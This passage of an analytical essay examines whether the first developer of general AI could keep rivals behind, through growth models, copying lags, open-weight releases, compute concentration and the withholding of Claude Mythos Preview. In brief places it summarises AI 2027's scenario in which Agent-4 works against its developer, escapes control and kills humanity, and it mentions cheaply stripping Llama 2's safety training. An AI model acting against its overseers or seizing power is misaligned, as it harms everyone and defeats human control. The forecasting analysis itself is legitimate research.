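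The formula also can't hold near its limit, because it makes software quality infinite just after month 23. Software quality would double every six days by month 22, and every ten or eleven hours by month 23. A developer whose important experiments take weeks couldn't improve its software that fast, however clever its AIs were. The ratio of 485 is therefore much less believable than the ratio of 3.4.

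A sudden increase in speed could create a large gap even if growth didn't accelerate afterwards. Suppose both developers' software doubles every four months until the leader automates its research and starts improving eight times as fast, doubling about every two weeks. By the time the follower automates its own research four months later, the leader's software has doubled eight more times and is 256 times as capable as the follower's. If both then improve at the same steady rate, the ratio stays at 256. Davidson and Houlden's median for the initial speed-up was eight, so this route to a large gap requires less optimistic assumptions about k. However, the leader has to switch from human research to AI research all at once. If the switch took a year, the follower would already have most of the benefit by the time the leader finished.

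A software ratio also doesn't account for who has more chips. A follower with ten times the chips could, for the moment, match the research effort of a leader with software ten times as good. A software ratio of several hundred would be much harder to make up with hardware.

### Does copying speed up as much as invention?

The example assumes that the follower stays four months behind throughout. If copying sped up whenever invention did, the lag would shrink along with the doubling time. With k = 0.25 again, the follower would be four months behind at the start, less than one month at month 18, and six days at month 22. The leader would remain only about twice as capable as the follower, even in a hard takeoff.

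If copying sped up at first but could never take less than a month, the ratio at month 22 would be about 14, which is large enough to matter but far below 485. So the result depends heavily on whether copying includes steps that better AI can't shorten, such as getting hold of the leader's work or training a new model.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considered this problem for countries. He started from a model in which larger economies grow faster, so a country with an early lead eventually produces almost all the world's output. Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade with each other grow somewhat like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and by this reasoning it would need more than half to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thought it might reach that share. Britain's share of world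 output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculated that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

Davidson was less sure that the leader could stop others from copying. Even an announcement can help competitors, as the announcement of o1 did, and anyone who can buy a robot can take it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to foreign factories, because AI is worth more when it can direct workers and machines. He therefore expected a lot of copying unless a government made a large effort to prevent it.

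Kokotajlo disagreed in the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that leaks would stop once AIs replaced a project's staff, because no employee would know the important secrets and a human spy couldn't get a job in a data centre full of AIs. He also expected foreign engineers to take about as long as they do now to work out how a new product was made. If the leading country was advancing 100 times as fast as before, the engineers would finish long after the product had become obsolete.

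Davidson replied that an economy growing 100 times as fast would also move goods and adopt products faster. He saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since someone who copies a product starts with more clues than its inventor had. Kokotajlo then realised that Davidson was assuming both sides had similarly capable AI, while he himself was assuming that one side had superintelligence and the other had people. He agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil had their own superintelligent workers, copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

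They still disagreed about countries whose AI was a few months old. Davidson suggested Europeans could use Chinese and American AI to copy American inventions. Kokotajlo thought AI six months behind would be far too slow, and Davidson partly conceded. He estimated that in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, six months would be worth about a millionfold increase in effective compute, which combines better software with more chips. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he pointed out that Germany could still get the better AI if American companies competed to sell it.

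Kokotajlo's argument is stronger for a project that has already automated its research and keeps its AI to itself, while Davidson's is stronger when the owner sells access or several companies automate at about the same time. Recent lags between developers suggest that the second situation is quite likely, at least at first. Neither argument covers the theft of weights very well, since a successful theft could immediately cut the lag from months to days.

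Bostrom thought that a follower might need months to switch to the leader's approach, even if it could monitor the leader closely. In the comments on KatjaGrace's post, one reader asked why a follower that had obtained the code couldn't just run it. Another replied that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might depend on the leader's hardware. These delays are probably shorter now that most developers use similar models and chips, but a project in a hard takeoff could move away from those designs.

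### What happens when progress levels off

If k is below zero, the follower gains on the leader without copying anything. Suppose k is −0.25 and the follower is again four months behind. The leader starts out 2.1 times as capable but is only about 1.5 times as capable 22 months later, because four months of progress multiplies capability by a smaller and smaller factor.

Accelerating growth must eventually slow down. Suppose k is 0.25 and software can become at most a million times as good as it was at the start, the lowest limit that Davidson and Houlden considered. The leader reaches the limit after about 22 months, when it is about 1,800 times as capable as the follower. The follower reaches the same limit four months later, which ends the leader's advantage.

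In this example the leader is at least ten times as capable for just under eight months. The sudden stop exaggerates the peak, since progress would probably slow gradually as software approached its limit. The example still shows that a very large capability gap can be temporary. An owner that wanted lasting control would have to block its rivals during those months or use its lead to acquire something they couldn't copy later.

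Forethought suggests that energy and materials in space could serve this purpose. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. A country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead could stay richer than everyone else even after their technology caught up. It is unclear whether other countries would let it do so, or whether being first would bring much more than a fair share.

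A company would have to expand much faster than a country. Davidson imagines one that monopolises the best AI, buys $1 trillion of factories and machines, and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the machines could build copies of themselves and doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion of physical capital by then, more than the roughly $400 trillion he estimates for the rest of the world. If they doubled once a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion.

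Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after general AI arrived, so he bet against the company. He later decided he should have considered the much better AI that would follow a software intelligence explosion, which made the company's success more plausible. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial booms to overlap, with superintelligence rapidly designing new machines. Davidson thought industry might still have years of growth ahead when software levelled off, which would give other countries time to catch up. Nobody has measured how quickly robots can build more robots without much human help, and these forecasts are much weaker evidence than the forecasts for software.

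### Can a soft takeoff be enough?

Kokotajlo began his 2019 essay on soft takeoffs with military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the past 300 years a great power could have defeated the whole world as it was 30 years earlier.

To compare armies from different years, he borrowed the Elo ratings used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world in 1910. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was in that period.

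He thought a company could plausibly keep such a lead. Spying and leaks still depend largely on people, so they wouldn't become 10 to 100 times as common just because research sped up. AI companies can also survive for years on investors' money without selling their best work. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but an entire economy has far more ways to leak over several decades than one company has over a few years.

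The military comparison is rough. An army sent from 1939 to 1910 would have trouble finding fuel and spare parts, and the essay gives no data for its ratings. Its main scenario, in which the leader is one year ahead at first and six months ahead later, also seems to contain an arithmetic error. The essay equates six months with 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches the 30 years that Kokotajlo thought sufficient.

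Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 useful ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year. The follower is three years behind. If public discoveries then make everyone's progress ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

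Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars joining a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. The same happens to the two developers in the worked example. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

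The correction weakens the case for dominance in a soft takeoff. It matters less after crossover if the leader's own AIs make most of the discoveries it uses. Before then, as KatjaGrace notes, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving at a similar pace. A leader might begin its takeoff with a smaller head start than one would expect from its past record, because public research has sped up.

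Kokotajlo still believes that a 30-year lead would once have been enough, and that leaks won't speed up as much as technology. He also thinks that a company doing about 30% of all strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. This is a judgement and doesn't follow from his model, but it gives a reason to think a soft takeoff would be more dangerous if much of the research were concentrated in one secretive project. Christiano accepts that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he is much more doubtful that a company could.

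### The race in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put these ideas into a story in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of the Chinese company DeepCent in mid-2026 and has much more compute, so the Chinese government starts pooling the country's AI researchers and chips around DeepCent.

In February 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, a model that has made the company's algorithmic research about three times as fast. The US government responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its compute to a well-protected site. DeepCent can now use the stolen model for its own research.

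The theft narrows the gap but doesn't close it. OpenBrain has more chips and soon develops better models. By September 2027, DeepCent is about two months behind, and OpenBrain has Agent-4, which makes algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast as human researchers could. At that speed, two months would produce as much algorithmic progress as people could make in about eight years. At the rate Davidson estimates, a millionfold gain in six months, a two-month lead would be about a hundredfold advantage. By either measure, this lead is worth much more than the longer one OpenBrain had in 2026.

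OpenBrain then finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against it, and its leaders have to decide whether to slow down while DeepCent is so close behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and loses control of its AI, which makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart before AI kills humanity. In the other, the US government combines the compute of American companies, OpenBrain builds a safer system, and that system bargains with the Chinese AI. The American side comes out ahead in the second ending, but it doesn't shut down its rival simply by having a two-month lead.

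The scenario is fiction based on its authors' forecasts, so it can't show that events would happen this way, but it is useful for checking whether a set of assumptions fits together. The theft is plausible enough. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies believe the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies. His account is second-hand, and an intruder in a company's network may not be able to steal its largest models.

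In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario, AI 2027. It estimated that progress on the things it could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the less quantitative predictions were roughly on schedule. If the rest of the scenario slipped in proportion, Agent-4 would arrive around the end of 2028 instead of September 2027. The grading is much less informative about the takeoff itself, when AIs would be doing most of the research.

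### Which combinations support the argument

The table assumes that the first owner starts a few months ahead and has at least as much compute as its rivals. "Support" here means only that the capability gap becomes large, whether or not the owner could use it to block anyone.

| Speed of progress | What rivals can do | What happens to the gap | Support for the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates sharply | Follow the same path months later, without copying | Grows from about twofold to tenfold or more | Strong |
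| Jumps once, then stays steady | Automate their research months later | Becomes large and stays large | Strong |
| Accelerates sharply | Copy faster as the leader invents faster | Stays near twofold | Weak |
| Accelerates sharply | Steal weights repeatedly and run them on similar numbers of chips | Shrinks after each theft | Weak |
| Accelerates, then levels off | Follow the same path months later | Grows, then closes | Strong only if the owner acts in time |
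| Steady and slow | Follow the same path months later | Stays small | Weak |
| Soft takeoff driven mainly by public research | Use the same discoveries | Head start shrinks in time | Weak |
| Soft takeoff with much of the research inside one project | See little of the leader's work | May grow over several years | Moderate |
| Slows down | Follow the same path months later | Closes gradually | Very weak |

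## Judging whether open release would keep rivals in the race

A rival that couldn't build a general AI in time might still be able to download one. OpenAI's founders had a similar idea in December 2015, when they planned to give away their work so that no single AI would dominate.

### OpenAI's case for many AIs

In an email to Elon Musk that May, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman had written that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) described AI as an extension of individual human wills and wanted it "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the original, slightly more cautious wording, "as is possible safely", but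 the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

The journalist Steven Levy asked the two founders whether they would be empowering a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to do the same. He worried more about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

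The argument for open release depends on how close the AIs are in capability. If a hundred people have equally capable AIs and one of those people is malicious, the other ninety-nine can easily outmatch him. If his AI is a thousand times as capable as each of theirs, they probably can't. Open release therefore protects people from domination only if the open models stay fairly close to the best AI in existence.

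### Helping the least careful builder

Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex. He agreed that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly, because there would be many similar AIs and people could adjust them along the way. In a hard takeoff, he expected very little time between the first useful AI and the point where events became so confusing that nobody "has" the AIs. In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Owning a copy of the January version would give someone little influence over events a month later.

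Alexander also thought that openness would help careless builders finish first, if they had enough hardware. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes to make it safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to win. Dr. Amoral is faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can beat him only by attracting better researchers and keeping their discoveries private. If Dr. Good publishes his design, Dr. Amoral can run it on a supercomputer the same day.

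He didn't think the danger of monopoly justified this risk. If a company gained power slowly, the government could regulate it or break it up long before it rivalled the US military. Only a very fast takeoff could leave the government too little time to act. He conceded that Dr. Evil would be a real problem if an AI could improve that fast and still obey its owner, but he took this as a reason not to give Dr. Evil the research.

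Alexander was mainly concerned with human survival, but his argument also bears on who controls AI. If Dr. Good publishes his design just before a hard takeoff, Dr. Amoral may take the lead and everyone else could still be left behind within weeks, so the release would have replaced one possible monopolist with another.

### OpenAI becomes less open

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails (2026) published the exchange from the records of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Musk forwarded the message to OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, who summarised the essay's worry that if a hard takeoff happens and unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, releasing everything helps an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware".

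Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything in the short term because it helped with recruitment.

The need for money also pushed OpenAI away from its original plan. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that a general AI would need vast amounts of compute and billions of dollars a year, more than its founders thought a non-profit could raise. In its later Charter, OpenAI wrote that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* reports that OpenAI's new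 principles allow for periods when it would restrict access to its models for safety.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) points out the weakness of a promise like OpenAI's to share its AI. A project could publish its early work and then stop before the dangerous stage, which would bring many of the benefits of openness at little risk. But if the project can change its mind, nobody can count on it to share an advanced AI. Rivals who cut back their own research because they trusted the promise would be in a bad position when the project withdrew it.

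### Sharing science, code or weights

Bostrom treated openness as a matter of degree, with many separate choices about what to share. A developer could even put always-on webcams in its laboratory. For a rival trying to catch up, the most useful things to receive are these:

| What the developer releases | Work it saves a rival | What the rival must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Science | rediscovering the methods | software, data, and chips for training and use |
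| Source code | writing the software | data, and chips for training and use |
| Weights | training the model | chips to run it, plus software, data and more chips to build a successor |

Bostrom wrote mostly about the open release of science and code. He reasoned that if every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in compute and data. More developers would then be close to the front, and a small group would be less likely to keep the benefits for itself. Governments and rich companies would gain influence, since they can buy chips more reliably than they can buy a breakthrough. A leader would also find it harder to pause for six months of safety work, because a rival would probably carry on.

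He described one situation in which openness would help a small group to take over. Suppose the world already has enough chips for a general AI, but nobody has all the ideas needed to build it. Bostrom gives a simple formula. If researchers find a given idea at a rate of r per person per year, a group of n people working for y years finds it with probability 1 − e^(−rny). If the AI requires k separate ideas, the group finds them all with that probability raised to the power k. (This k has nothing to do with the k in the growth equation.)

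Suppose r = 0.1 and a project needs five ideas within a year. One person has a 9.5% chance of finding each idea, and a group of ten has a 63% chance. If everyone works in secret, the group has a 10% chance of finding all five, about 13,000 times the lone researcher's chance. If four of the ideas are already public, the group is only 6.6 times as likely as the lone researcher to find the last one. Open science gives many more people a chance to be first, but it doesn't stop the winner from pulling ahead once a takeoff starts.

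In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described disagreement about open release both within the AI safety field and outside it, and thought many people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create a general AI. Since then, open weights have become the most important form of release, because they let a rival skip the most expensive step. They still might not keep that rival in the race, for several reasons.

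### Arriving too late

Alexander returned to the subject in April 2025, after helping to write *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he put the best open models a year or two behind the leading companies, about as long as the scenario's intelligence explosion takes. So when the leading AIs pass human level, the open ones are only somewhat better than the best AIs of 2025 and can't act as a check on superintelligence.

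He probably overestimated the lag. By 2026 measurements, open models are about 4 to 8 months behind the best released models, or perhaps 7 to 13 months behind when unreleased models are included. But even an eight-month lag would be very long in the scenario. In September 2027, when OpenBrain's AI speeds up algorithmic research about fiftyfold, an open model eight months behind would match the AI the company had in January, when the speed-up was threefold at most.

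If takeoff lasted five years, an eight-month lag would be only about an eighth of it. Anyone using open models would reach most stages while the leader was still working on the next one. Whether open models would come too late therefore depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the models themselves.

The lag could also change. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that closed and open models would diverge much more, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models ...*, a LessWrong critique of scenarios that leave out open models, quotes this forecast and objects that the gap seemed to be closing. The measured gap has since widened slightly, though much less than Aschenbrenner expected. Astral Codex Ten suggests it might grow because, once AI is good at hacking, governments may press open developers to hold back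 their models until they can show that nobody can turn them into hacking tools.

### Keeping the best model inside

A company can release one model and keep a better one private. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a more capable model, without releasing its weights. Many people found gpt-oss useful, but its release didn't give competitors a copy of OpenAI's best model.

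During an intelligence explosion, the gap between released and unreleased models could become much larger. Alexander expects companies to release few new models at that stage, because they would rather use their resources to progress faster. An open copy of a research AI can then come only from a thief or from another developer that has built an equivalent.

AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) mentions that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in early 2024 that his company would build a general AI and open-source it, and that DeepSeek's representatives announced a similar intention a year later. Such promises are easy to reverse, as OpenAI's was. In April 2026, Meta kept the weights of its new leading model, Muse Spark, private. A developer that is behind has good commercial reasons to give its model away, since few customers would pay much for second best, but those reasons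 would disappear if it took the lead.

The first owner is therefore unlikely to release its AI openly. The second or third developer to reach general AI is more likely to do so, particularly if it doesn't expect to win the race on its own and would rather everyone had the technology than only one competitor.

### Finding enough chips

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the largest ones don't fit on an ordinary computer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 models, which were among the best open models of early 2026, have about a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte of memory at one byte each. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.13 terabytes, which is just enough. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $210,000 a year, which most universities and medium-sized companies could afford.

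Running a model for many users costs less than one might expect. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that its two main models served all their users for a day on an average of about 1,800 chips. They produced 168 billion tokens, at roughly 20 tokens a second for each user, so they were writing more than 90,000 answers at once. DeepSeek put the cost at about $87,000 a day, or $32 million a year, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

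A general AI might be much larger than a chatbot, and a researcher has to read longer documents. If each AI researcher needed 100 times as much computation as a chatbot conversation, the same 1,800 chips could still run more than 900 AI researchers. A rich university could then run more AI researchers than most AI companies have human researchers.

The researchers would then need chips to run experiments and train a successor, and chips are much harder to get. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. About 75% of the computing power in the paper's dataset was in the United States and 15% in China, and companies owned about 80%. These shares are rough, because the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world total and companies have built a great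 deal since, but compute is clearly concentrated in a few companies and two countries.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, defends the founders' original goal by arguing that nobody, including a well-behaved AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. But it acknowledges that the technology is moving away from that goal. The hobbyists of the 1970s could spread computing because small, cheap machines replaced large ones, whereas AI systems keep getting bigger and more expensive.

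The need for chips therefore probably wouldn't stop rivals from using an open general AI, but most of them would probably have too few chips to keep up with its owner. The exceptions would be the few companies and governments that already have at least as many chips as the owner.

### Improving a fixed copy

Downloaded weights stay the same while the leader's next model gets better. People can train them further, sometimes very cheaply. In the discussion of *It Is Untenable*, one reader described a small model called DeepScaleR, which $4,500 of extra training made competitive with leading models at high-school mathematics, though it was very poor at almost everything else. AI Frontiers reports that removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200. Such changes redirect abilities that a model already has, or strengthen a few of them, but they don't turn one generation of model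 into the next.

The objection that a downloaded copy stays fixed fails once an open model can do AI research, because its users can put thousands of copies to work designing a better model. Anyone with enough chips could start a second takeoff from a single download. The first owner could cancel a customer's account, but it couldn't recall weights that people had already saved. After an open release at this level, an owner that had relied on withholding its AI would have to block its rivals by other means.

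The reader who mentioned DeepScaleR worried that the decisive step might cost just as little. OpenAI's competitors worked out how to train reasoning models within months of seeing one. A future paper might show how to turn an existing open model of moderate size into a weak general AI. Thousands of people would then already have most of what they needed to build one, and the first owner would have gained little by keeping its own weights secure.

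Nobody has yet found such a method, and even the best closed models haven't started a self-sustaining acceleration. The possibility is still a good reason not to judge open models only by their current scores. It also makes the lag very important, because a second takeoff that starts eight months after the first isn't much help if the first takes only four months.

### Many builders, and one that listens

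Open developers can combine their efforts. Ten of them, each with a tenth of the leader's chips, together have as much compute as the leader, and they can share everything they learn. But they would repeat some of one another's experiments, and they couldn't easily run one large training job across their separate data centres.

A bigger difficulty is that the leader can read what open developers publish. Suppose an open project finds a trick that makes everyone's software twice as good. The leader adopts it and remains as many times ahead as before. The open developers narrow the gap only when they rediscover something the leader already knows. Open research is therefore very good at keeping followers level with one another but less good at helping them catch a leader who publishes nothing.

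Linux overtook commercial Unix through this kind of collaboration, but its builders had decades and were copying a system that hardly changed. They also worked on ordinary computers they already owned.

### Defending with an older model

People who only want to avoid domination may not need the best AI. A hospital could use an open model to search its own software for flaws. Once a flaw is fixed, no attacker can exploit it, however capable the attacker's AI. The hospital can also keep using the model if the leading companies cut off its access. Being able to defend themselves this way is the most practical benefit of open models for those who have no hope of leading.

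But the attacker needs only one flaw that the older model missed, and the best AI may find kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Having many AIs defending also wouldn't help much if attack costs less than defence. Bostrom gives the example of an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make but extremely expensive to protect against. In that case, giving everyone an AI mainly adds possible attackers. Altman's reply to Levy works only for dangers that a well-meaning majority can stop.

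Bostrom also doubted that having many AIs would protect people from the AIs themselves. Modern humans competed with each other, but that did not protect the other human species that lived alongside them. If most AIs came from the same open design, they might share the same hidden flaw.

Open models also help with defence only if they arrive in time. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, if the leader's attack takes 30 days and the defence takes three, a follower 60 days behind loses, but one with an open model only 15 days behind can hold out. Open models now lag by four months or more, so a new one would arrive in time only against a very slow attack, unless an earlier one was already good enough for defence.

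### The open models missing from the scenario

*It Is Untenable* criticizes *AI 2027* for mentioning open source only once, in passing, and never mentioning open models. In February 2028, the scenario's Safer-3 AI could plan the release of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might destroy the biosphere. If open models are a year behind, anyone could download an AI with that ability by February 2029. *It Is Untenable* asks how a model could be terrifying inside one company in 2028 but not worth mentioning when everybody had it a year later.

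Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a minor developer might release an equivalent of OpenBrain's February 2027 model sometime in 2028, but that by then an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. It could find terrorists who were using the open model, and limit the damage if it failed to stop them. He supposed that in the ending where the companies keep racing, the leader would attack any rivals that posed a real threat, though he expected few or none of them to pose one. He said that he wasn't confident about this and that the authors had had very little space.

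Kokotajlo also argued that in an intelligence explosion, a one-year lag "means irrelevance". The critic asked for surveys or research to support this. Kokotajlo replied that it followed from the takeoff speed in the scenario, and referred to his team's own forecasts. The inference is sound if the takeoff is that fast, but it can't persuade somebody who doubts the speed, and most of the disagreement seems to be about the speed.

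The two men were also worried about different things. A year-old model might help someone kill many people and still be useless for catching up with the leader. Kokotajlo has the better argument about who would lead, but a scenario meant to describe the whole world in 2027 should have explained what happened to the open models. This matters especially in the ending where OpenBrain slows down, because if a leader paused for six months and open developers didn't, an eight-month lag would shrink to two months.

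The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, raises a different objection in its commentary *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025). It calls the picture of one front-runner with competitors three or more months behind "very wrong", because OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others are so close together. Recent gaps of about two months between released models support this. If so, the first serious check on a front-runner like OpenBrain would be another closed company, which might have its own general AI before any open model was good enough to matter.

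### Testing whether a release changes who leads

We can estimate the effect of an open release from how far the open model lags behind the leader, how quickly the leader is improving, and how many chips the follower has. Suppose a developer's AI research labour equals its software quality multiplied by its number of chips. If the leader's software doubles in quality n times during the lag, a follower that downloads the open model needs 2^n times as many chips as the leader to match the leader's research labour on the day of the release.

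| Leader's software doubles every | Open model 4 months behind | 6 months behind | 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times the chips | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 64 times | 256 times |
| half a month | 256 times | 4,096 times | 65,536 times |

If the leader owned a tenth of the world's AI chips, everyone else together would have nine times as many. Even if they pooled all of them, they couldn't match the leader once its software had doubled in efficiency more than about three times during the lag. In practice they wouldn't pool everything, so fewer doublings would be enough for the leader to stay ahead.

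The release can change who leads. Suppose a small company gets the first general AI, and its software then doubles every four months. A large cloud-computing company has four times as many chips but is 18 months away from automating its own research. After six months, another developer releases an open model as good as the small company's first general AI. Suppose also that four times as many chips makes software research twice as fast.

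1. At month 6, the small company's software is 2.8 times as good as the open model.
2. The cloud company runs the open model on four times as many chips, so it has about 1.4 times as much research labour.
3. Its software now doubles every two months. By month 12, both companies' software is eight times as good as the first general AI.
4. The cloud company then pulls ahead, and it still has four times the chips.

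Without the open release, the cloud company would have started at month 18, when the small company's software was about 23 times as good as the first general AI. It would have caught up only at month 36, two years later than with the release. But the company with the most chips wins, and a university that downloaded the same model would still be far behind.

In a hard takeoff, the same release can leave the leader in place. Suppose the first owner's software doubles in quality every half month for four months, then reaches a limit at 256 times its starting quality. The largest follower has a quarter as many chips, and an open equivalent of the owner's first general AI again appears at month 6. At that point, the owner has 1,024 times as much research labour as the follower. Because the follower has fewer chips, its software doubles in quality once a month, so it needs eight months to reach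 the same limit.

The follower catches up in software at month 14, but it still has only a quarter of the owner's chips. By then, the owner has had ten months since the end of its own takeoff to stop the follower. If the follower had needed 18 months to build its own general AI, it would have caught up in software at month 26.

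## Checking what the first owner could do to stop rivals

A ten-month lead can stop a follower only if the owner uses the time, and some ways of using it need a much larger capability gap than others. The owner can refuse to share its AI even if it is barely ahead, but it would probably need an enormous lead to outgrow the world economy or disable another company's project.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

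On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, but withheld it from everyone except selected partners. The company claimed that the model was too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

AISI ran the model on the same 32-step network attack that it used to test open models. The AI starts without any passwords and has to work its way through about 20 machines to a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so before the end of the month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives its first result, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the two from May:

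| Result published | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| 13 May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| 13 May | newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but already available to the public. Within 23 days of Anthropic announcing a model that it would not sell to the public, people could therefore buy a similar one from a competitor. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that the two models performed similarly on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that sceptics used this to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's capabilities.

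Ten runs per model are too few to distinguish two successes from three, and even the difference between six and three could be luck. If two equally good models had ten runs each and completed nine in total, a split at least that uneven would happen about 37% of the time. But the newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, in 3 of 10 runs, so it was probably better.

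OpenAI must have been close already, and nothing Anthropic did with its own model could have changed that. Withholding a model keeps an ability exclusive until the nearest rival develops it independently. In this case the exclusivity lasted about three weeks, or somewhat longer if we count from the day Anthropic finished the model.

Those weeks still had some value. Anthropic used them to help defenders secure important software, through an initiative of more than $100 million. Rivals couldn't train their models on Mythos Preview's answers. Developers of open-weight models, which are about seven months behind on this attack, had nothing similar to offer. By mid-May OpenAI had matched the April version of Anthropic's model, but perhaps not the current one, because Anthropic had kept improving it.

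OpenAI tried a narrower restriction in September. Axios reported that it would limit the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers while selling the rest of the model widely. This costs much less revenue than holding back a whole model, but rivals can still learn from everything the public version does. It is too early to tell how long the restricted abilities will stay exclusive.

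Neither company tried to stop competitors from building an equivalent. The Mythos case therefore shows that withholding does little to block a rival that is weeks behind. It would be much more effective in a hard takeoff, where three weeks might cover several doublings.

### Growing too rich to challenge

The first owner might not need to block rivals if its economy became so large that nobody could afford to compete. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a contest between a leader and a follower, each of which could be one country or an alliance. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its gains produce further gains, so that its lead keeps growing despite anything the follower can realistically do.

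The model tracks gaps in technology, in deployment (how much of the economy uses AI) and in hardware. It measures them as logarithms, so zero means parity and 0.7 means that the leader is about twice as far along. Once any initial advantage has faded and while there are enough chips, two equations describe the yearly change in the technology gap x and the deployment gap z:

x' = a·x + b·z

z' = c·x + d·z

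- a is negative if rivals copy technology faster than the lead renews itself, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research so much that the lead feeds itself.
- b is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely.
- c is how much better technology encourages wider use.
- d is negative, because followers tend to catch up in adopting AI.

The gaps close if a + d is negative and b·c is smaller than a·d. Otherwise they grow. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are both −0.2, so copying alone would halve the technology gap every three and a half years. But b and c are both 0.9, so b·c is 0.81, far above a·d at 0.04, and the lead grows. Wider use improves the AI, which leads to still wider use, a loop Sytsma calls a development flywheel.

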